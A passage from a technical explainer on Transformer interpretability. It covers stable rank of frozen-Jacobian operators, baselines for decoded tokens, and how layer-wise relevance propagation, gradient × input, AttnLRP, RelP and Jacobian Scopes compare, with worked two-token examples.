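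To summarise a whole list of singular values, Golden uses the stable rank,

$$R=\frac{\sum_k s_k^2}{s_1^2}.$$

*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) notes that the stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and gives small singular values little weight. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes it as a measure of how skewed the singular values are. The matrix in the last example has a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.11, although nearly all of its output came from the second direction.

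Stable rank is also the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. If it is close to 1, the two norms are almost equal, so the token scores hardly depend on which one an analyst uses.

### The Marin sentence and a hundred phrases

For the Marin sentence in Llama 3.2 3B, the left singular vectors decode to candidates for the next word, including "first" and the model's actual prediction, "most". The right singular vectors decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear connection to the sentence. Golden gets much the same words more simply, by decoding the rows and columns of the blocks with the largest norms.

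The same analysis works on the operator from the input up to any layer. In the early layers, the decoded tokens are unintelligible. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and up to layer 10 the two leading singular vectors have little in common with those of the last layer. They begin to turn towards the last layer's vectors at layer 11, but a plausible next word, "only", doesn't appear until layer 19.

Golden gives a longer table for Qwen 3 14B, which completed the sentence with "only". At layer 22, many of the decoded tokens are code fragments, such as "getch". By layer 25, they include "bridge", "exit" and "highway", as well as "first" and "most". At layer 33, the last in the table, the leading direction for the first token decodes to "only", "first", "last" and "most", in that order. The table may instead describe Qwen 3 8B, because an earlier version of Golden's paper lists the same words at the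 same layers for that model.

The leading direction doesn't always rank the model's prediction first. For example, Gemma 3 4B completed the sentence with "Golden", but at layer 31, the last in the model's table, the leading direction for the first token still ranks "most", "only" and "one" ahead of it.

Golden also analysed 100 short phrases. The average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Qwen's values were higher than Llama's at later positions. The first-token figures may not be comparable, because Llama's inputs always start with a marker and Qwen's don't.

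With a stable rank of 1.01, the second singular value is at most a tenth of the first, and with 1.06 it is at most about a quarter. Golden concludes that language models "operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces" and that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the entire forward computation. In a comment under *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Golden adds that the detached Jacobian gives the exact dimensionality of the representation because it has no higher-order terms.

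### Whether low rank means a simple computation

For one fixed input, a rank-one operator always suffices, because the all-purpose matrix $f(x)x^{\top}/(x^{\top}x)$ has rank one. The same construction works token by token. If the block $M_j$ gives token $j$ the contribution $M_jx_j$, then the rank-one matrix

$$\frac{(M_jx_j)\,x_j^{\top}}{x_j^{\top}x_j}$$

gives it the same contribution. So it is no discovery that one direction per token can reproduce a prediction, since this holds for every model and every text.

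The frozen operator itself isn't guaranteed to have low rank. If the layers added nothing to the residual stream, the last token's block in Llama 3.2 3B would be the identity matrix, apart from any final normalisation, with a stable rank of 3,072. The low values are therefore a real property of these matrices. But rank is a poor measure of simplicity. The identity matrix has full rank, although copying a vector unchanged is about the simplest thing a model can do. A network that outputs a single number has an operator of rank one, even if it computes whether a 50-digit input is prime.

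The number of dimensions in which the output can vary is a different quantity again. Suppose a model receives $p$ and $q$ and outputs $(p,\,pq)$, and the analyst freezes $q$ in the product as a gate. The frozen operator is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\q&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank one. Yet changing $p$ and $q$ moves the output in two dimensions, and the ordinary Jacobian has rank two whenever $p$ isn't zero. Golden describes the decomposition as a measure of the local dimensionality of the surfaces on which the model's representations lie. The ordinary Jacobian is the matrix that measures this. The detached one leaves out the input's effect on the frozen factors, so the comment's point about higher-order terms is true only of the frozen copy of the model.

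The main directions for one input also need not match those for another. A hundred phrases with one direction each could together span a hundred dimensions.

Stable rank also depends on how the weights represent the model. RMSNorm multiplies each channel by a trained weight before the unembedding. Making one of those weights ten times larger and dividing the matching column of $W_U$ by ten leaves every logit unchanged. But suppose an operator ending just before the unembedding was the identity on two channels, including the rescaled one. Its diagonal entries change from 1 and 1 to 10 and 1, and its stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01. A single large channel can have the same effect in a trained model. If a block writes mainly to one of the very large activations that Ostrow and colleagues mention, its stable rank will be close to 1 whatever the text is about. Recomputing the stable rank without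 those channels would test this explanation.

### What to compare the rank with

Low rank would be better evidence about what the model has learned if untrained models didn't show it. There is some reason to think that they might. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, studied products of random weight matrices with fixed gates between them,

$$J_L=D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1,$$

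where the entries of each $W_l$ are independent Gaussian numbers and each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix that randomly switches neurons on or off. They proved that, with enough neurons always on, the leading singular values satisfy

$$\frac1L\log s_k\;\to\;\gamma_k,\qquad \gamma_1>\gamma_2>\dots$$

as the number of layers $L$ grows. The ratio $s_2/s_1$ therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, and the stable rank approaches 1 without any training.

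Golden observes that in Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the operator up to a given layer falls steadily with depth. Products of random matrices tend to show the same decline, and a frozen Transformer is also a product of weight matrices and diagonal gates, so the downward trend alone is weak evidence that the model is converging on an answer.

The very low values are harder to explain away. The theorem of Haas and colleagues describes the limit of great depth, and large language models are wide and comparatively shallow. For a product of $L$ independent Gaussian matrices of size $n\times n$, with $n$ much larger than $L$, the stable rank is about

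$$n\,\frac{L^L}{(L+1)^{L+1}}.$$

With $n=3{,}072$, this is 768 for a single matrix and about 40 for a product of 28, which is still far above 1.06. Residual connections, which this crude model lacks, would probably keep the stable rank even higher. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the figures in Llama and Qwen, though outsized channels or the structure of attention might.

Golden gives no baseline for the stable rank. The obvious one would come from running the same architecture with untrained weights on the same 100 phrases. The ordinary Jacobian would be a second useful baseline, but Golden compares it with the detached Jacobian only to see which reconstructs the output.

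*Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* (2026) includes such a control for a different kind of linear operator. It compares the operator's singular values with an empirical null spectrum and with a formula for random Gaussian data to tell when they show more structure than chance would produce. One could apply the same test to a frozen operator.

Even a convincing comparison would not show how many directions it takes to reproduce a prediction. The gap between "most" and "only" may be small compared with the length of the output vector, so a direction with a small singular value could change which word the model predicts. An analyst could test this by keeping only the strongest one, two or ten directions per token and counting how often the predicted word stays the same.

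### Baselines for the decoded words

Words such as "most" and "bridge" look like strong evidence that the directions mean something. For the left singular vectors, however, much of this follows from the low rank. If a block has a stable rank close to 1, token $j$'s contribution is approximately

$$M_jx_j\approx s_1\,(v_1\cdot x_j)\,u_1,$$

unless the embedding is almost perpendicular to $v_1$. The leading left vector then points along the contribution. The contributions add up to the model's output, so when one token supplies most of it, decoding $u_1$ amounts to decoding the output. It would be strange if the result were not a list of likely next words.

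This applies to a pattern that Golden found in 21 of the 100 phrases, where the leading directions of both models decode to common continuations. After "To see", for example, both decode to "the", "a" and "what". Golden takes this to support the hypothesis that the main axis of computation sets up a grammatical scaffold on which the model builds finer meaning. A simpler reading is that these are probable next words and the leading direction is close to the model's output.

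At intermediate layers, the fair baseline is the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream. If the logit lens also produces "bridge" at layer 25, the decomposition wasn't needed to find the word, although it may still show which input token contributed it.

Nothing in the construction forces the right singular vector $v_1$ to resemble the token's own embedding, so the appearance of "bridge" and "Marin" is more informative. It still needs a baseline, because a search for the nearest embeddings returns a list of words for any vector. If Llama's roughly 128,000 embeddings pointed in random directions, the best match for a random vector in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. Real embeddings cluster, so the actual baseline has to be measured. Reporting the similarities along with the words would let readers distinguish close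 matches from words that are merely the nearest available.

The weaker directions should be interpreted more cautiously. Golden uses the second and third left vectors to compare the two models. In 14 phrases, Llama's words were more abstract than Qwen's. For "Will break", Llama's included "confidentiality" and "promises", while Qwen's included "ties" and "neck". In 38 phrases, Qwen's vectors contained related words in other languages, such as the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window for "The broken". In 33 phrases, some of which may also be in the other groups, Qwen's vectors consisted largely of word fragments such as "ing" and "eer".

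The Chinese words are too specific to be an accident, and they are what one would expect from a model trained on a lot of Chinese. The contrast between abstract and concrete words is much more subjective, and it covers only 14 of the 100 phrases. The words can also be unstable, because a tiny change to the matrix can rotate two singular vectors into each other when their singular values are nearly equal.

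The Marin table leaves much room for interpretation. At layer 33, the weaker directions return "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa", which Golden describes as locations with notable bridges. But the same layer also returns "planet", "interior", "cabin" and "roots". Without the same table for a sentence unrelated to bridges, it is hard to know whether the place names mean anything.

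Golden reports no baseline for the decoded words, but researchers have tested a related method, the Jacobian lens. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2026. It averages ordinary Jacobians from a middle layer to the last one over many texts, then decodes the result with the unembedding. Ostrow and colleagues compared the lens's leading directions in four open language models with random directions and with those from three standard statistical methods. They measured how much a small change along each direction grows by the last layer, and how consistent its effect is across later positions and texts. On the whole, the lens's directions did better than random ones in every model. But in Qwen 3 14B, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, matched the lens on growth after the fifth direction.

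Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction with a large singular value in the averaged Jacobian can account for almost none or almost all of the variation in the activations. Their proof uses a two-dimensional counterexample, much like the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal.

According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, such decoded words are likely to include false positives and miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token. It also reports that versions of the lens restricted to a single token position only mildly outperformed the logit lens.

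A commenter on the review tested whether the lens could detect when a version of Qwen 2.5 7B was silently following a hint, using a criterion fixed in advance. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, against 0.690 for a baseline that only weighs the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set. On control inputs without the hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter counts that as chance, although the reported interval, from 0.532 to 0.659, is entirely above 0.5.

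## How the operator relates to gradients and relevance propagation

The class score divides one logit among the tokens and needs only one backward pass through the frozen model. Researchers were already using relevance propagation to compute almost the same score before whole-model operators appeared. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived their version in *XAI for Transformers* by correcting gradient × input, a simpler method whose scores don't add up to a Transformer's output.

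### Three ways to divide an output

Gradient × input multiplies each token's embedding by the true derivative of a logit $\ell_c$:

$$R_j=x_j\cdot\frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial x_j}.$$

For a linear function, gradient-times-input scores are the exact contributions of the inputs, and in a bias-free ReLU network they add up to the output. In other networks, their total is the rate at which the logit changes as all the embeddings are scaled by a common factor, and this rate may not be close to the logit.

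Integrated gradients averages this derivative on the way from a baseline $x'$:

$$R_j=(x_j-x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

Its scores always add up to $\ell_c(x)-\ell_c(x')$, by completeness. In the two-token example with a baseline of zero, the first token gets about 0.56 and the second about 6.00, which add up to the output of 6.5625. The frozen operator gave 0.4375 and 6.125.

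In practice, software averages the derivative at a limited number of points on the line, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) used 20 points. Choosing the baseline is harder. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because the choice of baseline can change the explanation a great deal, and a user without known correct answers cannot tune it.

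Completeness is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that a complete method whose attributions combine linearly when functions do can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to nearby changes in its input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the Transformer to measure how much each attention head mattered, so the propagation stopped at the heads.

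The basic rule applies to a linear layer $z_j=\sum_i h_iw_{ij}+b_j$. If output neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, input neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{h_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributes to the neuron. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron with relevance 1, they receive relevance 3 and −2. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With no bias and $\epsilon=0$, the total relevance is the same before and after the layer. This property, called conservation, is stricter than completeness because it applies at every layer as well as at the input.

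### Why gradient × input doesn't add up

Ali and colleagues wrote gradient × input as an LRP rule of its own. If a step of the model turns $x$ into $y$, the chain rule gives

$$R(x_k)=x_k\sum_m\frac{R(y_m)}{y_m}\,\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_k},$$

so one can check for each part of a Transformer whether the total stays the same.

It never does in layer normalisation. Ali and colleagues prove that

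$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_iR(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the small constant that the model adds to the variance. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the relevance gets through. Without the constant, the scores before normalisation sum to exactly zero, because $J(x)x=0$ there.

The tokens' total for a whole model usually isn't zero, because the residual stream carries the embeddings past the normalisation inside each layer. But that total can have the wrong sign. Take a pre-norm model with a final normalisation and no stabilising constants, and let $B^l$ be the vector that part $l$ of the model (an attention or feed-forward part) adds to the stream $x^l$. Rescaling the whole stream before part $l$ doesn't change $B^l$, so only the direct path carries the change onward. If $g^l$ is the gradient of the logit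 with respect to $x^l$, with dot products taken over all positions, then

$$x^{l-1}\cdot g^{l-1}=x^{l-1}\cdot g^{l}=x^l\cdot g^l-B^l\cdot g^l.$$

The final normalisation makes $x^L\cdot g^L$ zero, where $L$ here is the number of these parts. The embeddings' scores therefore sum to $-\sum_lB^l\cdot g^l$, the negative of the total that gradient × input assigns to everything the model added to the stream. If that total is positive, the tokens' scores must sum to a negative number.

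This may explain a result that surprised Ali and colleagues. They compared the sum of the scores with the output for two trained models, and the sum and output were almost anticorrelated in the model that classified images of digits. That model was a Graphormer, a Transformer for graphs that normalises before each part.

In attention, the trouble comes from the weights. If $e_j$ is the attention score for position $j$ and $v_j$ its value vector, the total going into a head with output $y$ differs from the total coming out by

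$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(e,v)^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial y}.$$

The covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. The factor of 2 appears because each attention score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling all the inputs quadruples it. Ali and colleagues state the result for scores and values that average zero, but it follows from the expressions in their proof without that condition.

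The two-token example has no normalisation, so it isolates the effects of attention and the activation function. The scores are $\ln3$ and $2\ln3$, the values are 1 and 2, and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the covariance is about 0.206. Attention with its residual connection outputs 3.75, but gradient × input totals about 4.162 for this step, which is higher by twice the covariance. Including the gate's response as well brings the total to the 8.14 found earlier.

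### Relevance as input times a frozen gradient

To restore conservation, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and normalisation scales as constants while computing the explanation. This makes attention and normalisation linear, so the basic LRP rule applies to both. The queries and keys receive no relevance because they influence the output only through the attention weights. In PyTorch, the method only requires applying `detach` to the attention weights and normalisation scales, then computing ordinary gradient × input.

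LRP also needs a rule for activation functions, usually the identity rule, under which a neuron has the same relevance before and after activation. With all three rules, LRP gives the class score of the frozen operator.

To prove this, let $g$ be the gradient of the logit in the frozen model. The claim is that the relevance of every number in the model is that number times its entry in $g$. This is true of the logit, whose relevance is $\ell_c$ and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true of the outputs of a linear layer, so $R_j=g_jz_j$. With $\epsilon=0$, the basic rule gives

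$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{h_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,g_jz_j=h_i\sum_jw_{ij}g_j=h_ig_i.$$

The last step is the chain rule. The same calculation covers residual additions, attention with fixed weights and normalisation with fixed scales, because they are all linear.

For an activation function, the frozen derivative is the gate value $\phi(z)/z$. If $g_{\text{out}}$ is the gradient at its output, then

$$z\,g_{\text{in}}=z\,\frac{\phi(z)}{z}\,g_{\text{out}}=\phi(z)\,g_{\text{out}},$$

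so the relevance is the same on both sides, as the identity rule requires. Repeating these steps back to the embeddings gives

$$R_j=x_j\cdot g_j=w_c^{\top}\,\mathcal T_{nj}\,x_j,$$

which is the class score that Atad and colleagues compute from their tensor. Arras and colleagues published the proofs for the separate rules in 2025, noting that others had used the shortcut without a complete set.

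LRP gives the same numbers in the two-token example without using derivatives. The output of 6.5625 is the sum of 3.75 from the residual connection and 2.8125 from the feed-forward layer. The identity rule passes the 2.8125 back unchanged to the same 3.75, giving it a total relevance of 6.5625. That 3.75 is the sum of 2 from the residual connection, 0.25 from the first token and 1.5 from the second. Dividing the relevance in these proportions gives 3.5, 0.4375 and 2.625. The first token gets 0.4375, and the second gets 3.5 + 2.625 = 6.125.

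Ali and colleagues tested a version that Achtibat and colleagues call CP-LRP (for conservative propagation). It froze the attention weights and scales but used ordinary derivatives everywhere else, including in the activation functions. This makes no difference with ReLU, but with GELU or Swish the scores are no longer those of the frozen operator and need not be conserved. Ali and colleagues still found the totals much closer to the model's output than with gradient × input. They suggested that biases caused the remaining gap, though a smooth activation function would have added to it.

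### Where the equality fails

The equality still holds when layers have biases. Each bias is part of $z_j$ in the denominator, which cancels, so each token's relevance still equals its class score. As with the operator, these scores sum to the logit minus the bias term. Some versions of LRP include the bias term in the total by dividing each bias's relevance equally among the layer's inputs, but the tokens' relevances then no longer match their class scores.

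The stabilising constant $\epsilon$ in the LRP rule makes its results differ slightly from those of the gradient version. A neuron with $z=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ passes on only $0.1/0.11$, or 91%, of its relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes the gradient version as equivalent to LRP up to a rescaling of each layer, but the scaling factor varies between neurons, so it can also change the relative relevance of tokens. Arras and colleagues see an advantage in the gradient version because it involves no division and so needs no stabilising constant.

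Products such as the one in SwiGLU are the third difficulty, because LRP has more than one rule for them. One rule gives all the relevance to a chosen factor. When Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to gated layers for comparison, they treated the Swish branch as a constant, as Golden does, and passed relevance only through the linear branch. The half-rule instead gives each factor half the relevance. For the SwiGLU unit described earlier, it gives the average of the other two operators.

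LRP users also replace the basic rule for linear layers, particularly with images. Achtibat and colleagues found the scores for image Transformers noisy and used the $\gamma$-rule there, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −2 from two inputs. With $\gamma=0.25$, the rule increases the 3 to 3.75 and leaves the −2 unchanged. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the inputs scores of about 2.14 and −1.14 instead of 3 and −2. In the limit of large $\gamma$, the first input receives all the relevance.

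Arras and colleagues show that input times a modified gradient can also implement that limiting case. The scores still come from a matrix, but it contains altered weights, so the operator no longer follows the model's own computation.

### One explanation or all of them

The frozen operator contains the relevance scores for every possible output token. LRP computes the scores for one output at a time, which takes a single backward pass, while computing the full operator takes one pass for each output channel.

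An analyst can explain why the model preferred "most" to "first" with one backward pass from the difference of the two logits, without the operator. Arras and colleagues explain the choice between singular and plural verbs this way. The operator is worth computing when the question concerns many outputs together, such as which directions in a block are strongest.

LRP also scores the neurons inside the model, since its backward pass goes through them. An operator from the embeddings to the output has no entries for these neurons, so an analyst would need to build separate operators for the intermediate layers.

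Ali and colleagues measured the single pass at 0.012 seconds per film-review sentence, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient × input. It is faster because detaching removes some of the derivatives. The main requirement is memory, because the software has to keep the forward pass's intermediate values. Checkpointing stores only some of these values and recomputes the rest, so memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, but it requires a second forward pass.

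ALTI-Logit, which Arras and colleagues compare with LRP, freezes the same attention weights and scales but does not trace feed-forward outputs back to the tokens. Each feed-forward layer has its own share of the logit, so the token scores add up to the logit only when these shares are included. Unlike LRP, ALTI-Logit combines layers by multiplying tables of token scores, as its predecessor ALTI did.

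### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues objected that freezing the attention weights leaves the queries and keys unexplained, although they determine where each head attends. Their method, AttnLRP, assigns relevance to these vectors using two new rules.

An attention head multiplies each attention weight by a value. Ordinary gradient × input would credit the full product to both factors, doubling the total, so AttnLRP gives half to each. Achtibat and colleagues derive this split from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order of adding the factors. If an absent factor counts as zero, the product stays zero until the second factor is added. That factor gets all the credit, and each factor is second in half of the orders.

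The attention weights now have relevance of their own, which has to pass back through the softmax. For attention scores $e_j$ and weights $a_j$, the rule is

$$R(e_j)=e_j\Big(R(a_j)-a_j\sum_mR(a_m)\Big).$$

Arras and colleagues prove that this rule is gradient × input applied to the softmax. It doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ zeros outputs $1/N$ for every position, as if it contained a bias. Part of the output therefore doesn't come from the scores, and the corresponding relevance stays with this implicit bias.

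The two-token example shows how much this can matter. The head's output of 1.75 has a relevance of 3.0625, of which half, about 1.53, goes to the attention weights. The softmax rule turns this into −0.18 for the first attention score and 0.36 for the second, leaving about 1.35 unassigned. After dividing each score's relevance between its query and key, the tokens' totals are as follows:

| | First token | Second token | Sum |
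|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen operator | 0.4375 | 6.125 | 6.5625 |
| AttnLRP | 0.129 | 5.083 | 5.212 |
| Gradient × input | 0.086 | 8.055 | 8.141 |

AttnLRP leaves a fifth of this output unassigned. One could also build a matrix for AttnLRP, since its modified gradient is a linear function of the chosen output direction. That matrix would fail Golden's reconstruction check, because multiplying it by the embeddings gives 5.212 rather than the model's output.

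Earlier versions of LRP forced the softmax to conserve relevance, either by distributing the implicit bias among the scores or by applying the identity rule. Achtibat and colleagues explain that this goes wrong because an attention score of zero can then receive relevance, and the next step back divides by that score, with only the tiny $\epsilon$ keeping the denominator from being zero. On one passage with Llama 2 7B, these versions produced values up to about $10^{15}$ in magnitude, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

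The softmax rule can also miss the influence of the queries and keys. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the term in brackets is close to zero for every position, so almost no relevance reaches them. The derivative is small because a slight change to the scores would barely move the weights, even if a large change would.

AttnLRP treats normalisation and activation functions as the frozen operator does, with constant scales and the identity rule. In SwiGLU layers it uses the half-rule. Mixture-of-experts models have another softmax in the router, which weights each expert network's contribution, and AttnLRP propagates relevance through it too.

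Achtibat and colleagues also derive the normalisation rule from a Taylor expansion around zero instead of around the actual input. In this expansion, each output channel depends on a single input channel, and they assign the leftover constant to that same channel. This assignment produces the identity rule whatever the size of the constant, so the derivation gives little independent support for freezing the scale.

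Achtibat and colleagues' software computes relevance explicitly at each layer. Arras and colleagues showed that detaching half of each product gives the same result with ordinary automatic differentiation and runs about 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

### Comparing two inputs, and giving credit to position

Activation patching measures the causal effect of a component, such as a head or a feed-forward layer. It replaces the component's activation with the one from a second input, the patch input, and reruns the model. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, so attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the ordinary gradient.

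Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in activation but replace the gradient with LRP's coefficient. For a component with activation $n$, the estimate is

$$\big(n(x_{\text{patch}})-n(x)\big)^{\top}\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the gradient of the frozen model with respect to $n$, with the half-rule for gated products. RelP holds attention weights constant, so in this respect it follows CP-LRP and not AttnLRP. Its scores estimate the effect of a replacement and aren't meant to add up to the output.

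If the component is a token's embedding, RelP uses the frozen operator to predict what happens when another token takes its place. The earlier replacements in the two-token model can serve as a test:

| New first token | Actual change in output | RelP | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.99 | +0.88 | +0.17 |
| −1 | +0.28 | −0.88 | −0.17 |

RelP is closer in the first row. In the second, both estimates have the wrong sign, and RelP has the larger error. Neither estimate can be right in both cases, because a linear prediction must change sign when the replacement moves the embedding the same distance in the opposite direction. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that the frozen gradient is better on average for the task they tested.

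In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that LRP methods neglect a token's position. In models that add a position vector $P_i$ to the word embedding $E_i$, they divide the relevance of the sum between the two vectors in proportion to their entries. They prove that total relevance isn't conserved if the position's share is ignored. The frozen operator already allows this kind of division for such models.

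In Llama and similar models, position enters only through the rotation of queries and keys, so any method that freezes the attention weights assigns no relevance to position. Bakish and colleagues therefore start from AttnLRP, which does assign relevance to the rotated queries and keys, and pass half of that relevance to the rotations. A token's final score is the relevance of its embedding plus a position term from each layer.

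That last sum includes only positive amounts. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance in these models, but the scores they report don't add up to the output because they leave out the negative parts. These scores, like rollout's, also can't show that a token counted against the prediction.

### Using the ordinary Jacobian

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, freeze nothing. If $y$ is the model's final vector after the last normalisation and $J_j=\partial y/\partial x_j$ is the ordinary Jacobian for token $j$, the token's score is

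$$\lVert v^{\top}J_j\rVert_2$$

for a chosen direction $v$. This is the most that $y$ can move along $v$, to first order, per unit of change in the embedding. The score measures sensitivity and is never negative. It doesn't depend on which way the embedding itself points, so it isn't a share of the output, and conservation isn't relevant to it.

The three versions differ in the direction they use. Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of a chosen word and measures how sensitive that word's logit is to each token. In the two-token example, if the output is the logit, the scores are the entries of the ordinary Jacobian, 0.086 and 4.027.

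Fisher Scope concerns the whole distribution over next words. Liu and colleagues measure change in that distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the original input is therefore zero, and a first-order method finds nothing. The second-order effect depends on the matrix

$$F=W_U^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W_U,$$

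where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. The logits determine $p$, so computing $F$ requires no extra passes through the model. Fisher Scope takes $v$ to be the direction in which $F$ is largest. Liu and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as translation, where several next words may be equally good and explaining only one of them would be arbitrary.

Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. A longer $y$ widens the differences between logits and makes the prediction more confident, so the score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence. However, RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before multiplying its channels by trained weights. If those weights were all equal, $y$ would always have the same length and every score would be zero. In models that use RMSNorm, the scores therefore depend on how unequal the weights are.

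### The methods compared

The computation listed below is for one text and, except in the frozen operator's row, one chosen output. Here $d$ is the number of channels in the output vector.

| Method | What it holds constant | Do the scores sum to the output? | Second input needed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Nothing | Not in a Transformer | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Nothing | Yes, to the difference from the baseline's output | Yes, a baseline | 1 forward and 1 backward per point, often 20 or more points |
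| Frozen operator, one output position | Attention weights, scales, gate values | Yes, apart from the bias term | No | 1 forward, $d$ backward |
| LRP with the identity rule | Same as the frozen operator | Yes, apart from biases and $\epsilon$ | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| CP-LRP as Ali and colleagues tested it | Attention weights, scales | Approximately; biases and smooth activations cause gaps | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
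| AttnLRP | Scales, gate values, half of each product | No; the softmax and biases keep a share | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| RelP | Attention weights, scales, gate values, half of each gated product | No; they estimate the effects of replacements | Yes, a patch input | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Positional LRP | Same as AttnLRP | No; the final score omits negative parts | No | About 1 forward, 1 backward |
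| Jacobian Scopes | Nothing | No; they measure sensitivity | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |

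## What the operator leaves out about attention, gates and normalisation

In the two-token example, the frozen operator attributes 0.4375 of the 6.5625 output to the first token. Subtracting that contribution leaves 6.125, but setting the token's embedding to zero and rerunning the model raises the output to 6.66.

The first token adds a little to the output, but it also takes a quarter of the attention away from the second token, whose value is twice as large. The operator holds that quarter fixed. It describes how information moved through the model in one run, and leaves out how the input determined the attention weights, gates and scales.

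### Contribution and causal effect

In a model without biases, the output at the last position is $y(x)=\sum_j\mathcal T_{nj}(x)\,x_j$. As Golden points out, each block $\mathcal T_{nj}$ depends on the entire input but multiplies only its own token's embedding. Token $k$ therefore supplies $x_k$ and also helps to determine every other token's block. If $x'$ is the input with $x_k$ set to zero, the output changes by

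$$y(x')-y(x)=-\mathcal T_{nk}(x)\,x_k+\sum_{j\ne k}\big(\mathcal T_{nj}(x')-\mathcal T_{nj}(x)\big)\,x_j.$$

The term before the sum is the token's contribution with its sign reversed, and the sum is the change in the other tokens' contributions. In the example, the second token's contribution rises from 6.125 to 6.660, so the output changes by −0.4375 + 0.535, or about +0.098.

Most of the rise comes from attention. With a zero embedding, the first token's attention score falls from $\ln 3$ to 0, which lowers its weight from 0.25 to 0.1 and raises the second token's from 0.75 to 0.9. The gate value changes too:

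| What the model recomputes after the first embedding becomes zero | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the frozen operator's prediction) | 6.125 |
| The gate only | 6.076 |
| The attention weights only | 6.650 |
| Both (the real model) | 6.660 |

Recomputing the gate lowers the output by 0.05 if the attention weights stay frozen, but raises it by 0.01 if they change as well. So adding up a separate effect for each frozen quantity can't correct the operator.

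The contribution describes how the output came together in one run, such as how much of the logit of "most" came from the vector for "Marin". Determining whether the model would still have chosen "most" without "Marin" requires the causal effect. Someone who wants to edit a prompt, or to check whether a decision depended on an applicant's name, also needs the causal effect.

Causal effects have their own drawbacks. They depend on what replaces the token. Replacing the first embedding with −1 raises the output to 6.84, replacing it with 3 raises it to 8.55, and masking the token, so that the second one gets all the attention, raises it to 7.05. The effects of removing different tokens also may not add up to the output, and measuring each effect takes another run of the model. Contributions come from a single run and add up to the output, apart from the bias term.

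### A small case for each frozen quantity

Suppose an attention head gives half its attention to each of two tokens, whose value vectors are 0 and $v$. The head outputs $0.5v$, and the frozen operator attributes all of it to the second token. If the analyst masks the zero-value token, the softmax gives the second token a weight of 1, and its contribution doubles to $v$. The zero-value token's score of 0 correctly reflects what it added to the output, but leaves out that its presence halved that output.

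In many attention heads of large language models, the marker at the start of the text can contribute almost nothing, although its attention weight determines how strongly every other token contributes.

A gate can hide the effect of one token blocking another. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −3 to the input of a ReLU neuron with no bias. The total is −1, so the neuron's output and gate value are 0, and both tokens score 0. Without the second token, the neuron would output 2. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a circuit of this kind in a language model, where units that respond to familiar names suppress units that would otherwise make the model decline to answer. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing why the units for declining were inactive, which a method that follows only active units can't show.

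In SwiGLU layers, freezing the Swish branch can hide a token's effect even when the unit is active. A token that affects only that branch gets no score, even if removing it would reduce the unit's output to zero.

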